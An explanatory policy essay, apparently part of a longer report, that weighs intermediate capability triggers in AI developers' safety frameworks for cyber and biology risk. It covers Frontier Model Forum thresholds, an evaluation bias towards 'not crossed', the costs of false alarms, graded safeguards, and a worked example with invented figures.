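Some companies already have levels below their main thresholds. Google's alert threshold marks when a model is getting close to the critical level, but it doesn't specify a step of an attack. Microsoft comes closer to a threshold for partial capability. According to a table that the Frontier Model Forum compiled from its members' policies, Microsoft divides cyber ability into low, medium, high and critical. A model is at the medium level if it helps a low-skilled person with simple attacks by partly automating separate tasks, such as picking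 targets and planning, "but not execution". This description concerns fairly crude attacks, so a model that excelled at finding flaws in browsers would not fit it well.

The Forum itself describes two core thresholds on which its members largely agree. One is significant help for people with little cyber expertise, and the other is an attack that a model carries out from start to finish without people. It calls the discovery of zero-days a "critical escalation point", and it also lists five abilities that suggest a model may have reached one of the core thresholds:

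- planning an attack
- discovering a new zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
- gaining wider permissions inside a system
- attacking a hardened target independently

The first four are partial capabilities, and a developer could turn each into a separate trigger with little extra work because evaluators already test for them. The Forum instead advises developers to consider all five together as evidence for the core thresholds, since abilities can reinforce one another. Separate triggers could miss a model that is mediocre at all of the first four, even though it could be more dangerous than a model that is excellent at only one.

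In biology, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum describes emerging agreement on a single core threshold. The clearest proposal for an earlier threshold is *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. It proposes keeping the upper levels as red lines and adding warning levels between them, each linked to a bottleneck that a model has eased. The triggers would use things a company can measure, such as how much faster people finish a task or how often an expert has to correct the model. The author admits lacking the expertise to say what the levels should be.

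### A bias towards "not crossed"

The same post argues that honest evaluators will tend to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold at the end of the chain, which would matter even if nobody adopted the post's proposal. A company can't ethically test whether its model could take someone all the way to a biological weapon, so it has only partial evidence, such as knowledge tests and graded plans. To conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, the company needs evidence that nearly every step is within reach, whereas one missing or uncertain step is enough to conclude that it hasn't.

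Suppose an attack has five steps, a model can help with all of them, and tests at each step have an independent 80% chance of producing convincing evidence that it can. Evaluators will have convincing evidence for all five steps only 33% of the time (0.8^5), so they will usually conclude that a dangerous model has not crossed a threshold that requires all five. A trigger at one of the steps would miss the model only 20% of the time.

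The post's main example is Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed below CB-2 while adding safeguards anyway. This fits the argument but doesn't show that the rating was wrong. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next model, agreed that it probably did not cross CB-2, despite doubts about the evidence. A method that leans towards "not crossed" can still be right about a model that is below the threshold.

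The bias also depends on where the burden of proof lies. When Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it called this a "precautionary and provisional action" (noted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). It acted because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Under that rule, uncertainty about one step counts in favour of safeguards. A developer could remove most of the bias this way without adding any levels. The safety margin in the EU code has a similar purpose.

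If a developer must assume a model has crossed its highest threshold whenever it can't show otherwise, weak tests alone could force it to lock down a harmless model or stop training. Companies will resist such a rule or find reasons to feel certain their models fall below the threshold. Intermediate levels make it easier to admit doubt, because the response to an uncertain result can be milder than the response to a clear one.

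### What earlier triggers would gain

Strong safeguards take time to build, and a trigger at an earlier step gives a developer a reason to start. At OpenAI, exploit primitives appeared in Sol at least four weeks before the company began applying stricter controls to Astra. An earlier trigger relies on a test result that already exists, not on a forecast of when models will reach the main threshold. Signatories of the EU code must make such forecasts, which could make a separate trigger unnecessary if they were accurate, but forecasts in this field have been poor. OpenAI expected to finish defining its Critical safeguards before any model reached that level, and it was still writing them when Astra did.

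An early trigger gives warning only if the partial ability appears first, in a model that somebody tests. Anthropic's models could find vulnerabilities well before they could develop exploits, so a trigger based on finding them would have given warning. If a new model gains both abilities at once, it reaches the early trigger and the main threshold together. Warnings are likely to be longer in biology, where a person with a good design still has months of physical work to do, unless automated laboratories shorten that work.

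Single steps are also easier to test than whole attacks, and a failure at one step is more informative. But a developer that measures only what is convenient could miss a model like Kimi K3, which completed an attack despite its poor browser exploits. The best answer is to keep the main threshold and add separate triggers alongside it, so that the developer still acts if a model completes an attack by an unexpected route.

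A third reason for earlier triggers is that some attackers can do the remaining steps themselves. CSIS defines a dangerous capability as one that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", which a model can do without completing an attack. An expert team that lacks only flaws to exploit needs only a model that finds them. The usual objection, that such teams are dangerous without AI, is much weaker for a team that is missing one skill. Thresholds that count only complete attacks are worst at detecting help to such a team, because the model never has to do the whole attack, and California's cyber clause has the same weakness.

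### What they would cost

Most people who use a partial capability are not attackers, and even vetting meant to help them has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that small organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements and could lose access to useful AI, while a determined attacker can forge credentials or recruit someone who already has access. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper on specialised biology software, weighs proposals for managed access against their effect on beneficial research and recommends more proportionate measures.

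Supporters of separate triggers can reply that a trigger doesn't have to restrict anyone. It could lead to closer monitoring, more testing or earlier work on securing the model's weights, none of which stops a programmer from finding a bug. This is a good reply as long as developers and governments stick to mild responses, but since the export order, defenders have reason to doubt that they will.

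More triggers also mean more false alarms. If a developer has five triggers, each with an independent 10% chance of going off for a harmless model, at least one will go off for 41% of harmless models. Staff who see frequent false alarms may soon stop taking alarms seriously.

How much this matters depends on how burdensome the response to an alarm is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that failing to respond to a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 units, closer monitoring a loss of 1, and delaying the release a loss of 30. If either response would prevent all the harm, monitoring is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%, and a delay only when it is above 30%. In practice, monitoring would prevent only some of the harm. If it prevented a fifth, it would be worthwhile above 5%, still far below 30%. An unreliable alarm can therefore justify a less burdensome response, such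 as monitoring, even when it doesn't justify a delay.

Another objection is that many partial skills are already available to everyone. If a free model can find the same flaws, restricting a commercial one inconveniences honest users, while attackers can switch to the free one. The legal texts differ on how much this should count. Senate Bill 53 does not treat information as a catastrophic risk if people can get it in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore be excused if the information is in a textbook or on a website, but not if the only other source is a rival's model. The European Commission's chapter is more lenient on protection against theft, and exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

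Both positions make sense for what they cover. Securing a model's weights achieves little if a thief can download a better model. But if every developer could excuse its own model by citing the others', none would be responsible for the help that models give. Free models may also be less reliable or need more skill to use, as AISLE's experiment suggested when cheap models needed a person or other software to direct them to the right code. A trigger could account for this by being based on how much better a new model is than those people can already download. This would exclude old skills, but the same model could be above the trigger in January and below it in June as free models improve.

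Finally, a level stops distinguishing between models once all of them have passed it, as happened with Google's cyber alert and OpenAI's High rating. Lower levels would reach that point even sooner. Such a level can still be useful because its safeguards stay in place, but it no longer serves as a warning. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring a tier that the model has not reached, so a developer whose model passes the top tier has to write another. The new tier can satisfy this rule even if it is far above the old one, which would leave the developer without a nearby warning.

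### Matching the response to the step

Several of these objections are really objections to strong responses, so a developer could meet them by making the response depend on the step. CSIS recommends something similar when it advises that safeguards should target the specific barrier that AI is weakening. The EU code's examples of safeguards already range from monitoring what users ask, through limiting access to vetted users, to withholding a model's weights. A graded scheme might look like this:

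| What the model can do | Cyber | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Monitor use, give defenders early access | Monitor use, warn companies that make DNA or chemicals |
| Part of weaponization | Vet users who want exploits, start building stronger security | Vet users who want advanced design or troubleshooting help |
| An end-to-end attack, or enough help to make one likely | Restrict release, protect the weights against the best-resourced thieves, pause if necessary | The same |

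In the first row, monitoring means looking for patterns over time. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a user who makes many requests in an hour about increasingly specific exploit techniques, even though no single request would set off a filter. Someone checking their own product may behave similarly, so an analyst has to look at the context before blocking anyone. The Forum acknowledges that reviewing use by hand is slow and that detecting abuse without intruding on users' privacy is hard.

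In biology, more can be done outside the model, because a design is harmless until someone makes it. If a model becomes good at design, governments can strengthen DNA order screening instead of restricting the model. But CSIS reports that an update to the US screening framework was due in August 2025 and was still unfinished a year later. A developer that relaxes its safeguards because society has other barriers should check that those barriers are in place.

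In cyber, the corresponding response to models that find flaws is to repair those flaws faster. Early access for defenders helps most with this. A trigger could require developers to provide it when a model first becomes much better at finding flaws. The developer would have to offer the model to the maintainers of important software some weeks before everyone else, as Anthropic did voluntarily with Project Glasswing. This would make the partial capability an advantage for defenders, at least until attackers get a similar model.

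The milder responses, such as monitoring and vetting users, work only if the developer runs the model on its own computers. Nobody can monitor or vet the users of a model whose weights are public or stolen. The decision to release an open-weight model is the developer's last chance to apply safeguards that depend on access, so it can't monitor users once the model can find weaknesses and save vetting for later. Before release, it has to judge what people could do with the model over several years, with better tools.

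### One model under two designs

A hypothetical developer trains three versions of a model, four months apart. Its evaluators test each version on finding flaws, building exploit primitives and completing an attack in a cyber range. All the figures are invented.

| Version | Month | Finds the flaw | Builds a primitive | Completes the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 5% | 0 of 10 |
| B | 4 | 80% | 50% | 0 of 10 |
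| C | 8 | 85% | 90% | 4 of 10 |

The security the developer needs for a model that can complete attacks takes six months to build.

Under the first design, the only threshold is the completed attack. The developer releases A and B without special safeguards. It starts building the security in month 8, when it tests C, and finishes in month 14. For those six months, it must either keep C locked away or use it with protection that it considers inadequate.

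The second design keeps that threshold and adds two triggers. The first requires monitoring once a model finds more than 60% of the flaws. The second requires vetting users who want exploits and starting work on security once a model builds primitives for more than 40%. Monitoring begins with version A. Vetting and the security work begin with version B in month 4, so the security is ready in month 10 and version C has to wait only two months.

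The second design saves four months because B came four months before C. If C had followed B after one month, the design would have saved only one month. If the developer had gone straight from A to C, it would have saved no time, though the staff would still have learned from the monitoring. The benefit depends on how far apart the abilities appear, which the developer doesn't know when it writes the triggers.

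The designs also differ on version B. Under the first, anyone can use B for four months to build exploit primitives. A beginner could probably do little with them, but an experienced exploit writer could finish some of the attacks. B's ten failures on the range don't measure what it could do for that person, and they would be weak evidence even about what B could do alone with a larger budget. Under the second design, the exploit writer has to apply for access or try to get around the filters.

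Vetting also delays everyone else who wants exploits from version B. If 2,000 defenders need them during those four months and vetting takes each of them a week, it uses up about 40 years of their working time in total. If C and later versions had then failed all ten attacks, the security work would have been premature, and the only benefit of the vetting would be whatever it stopped a few skilled attackers from doing with B. A developer that considers this too great a burden could keep the second trigger but attach only the security work to it, leaving exploits open to all users under monitoring. It would still save the four months, but it would be accepting the risk from the exploit writer.
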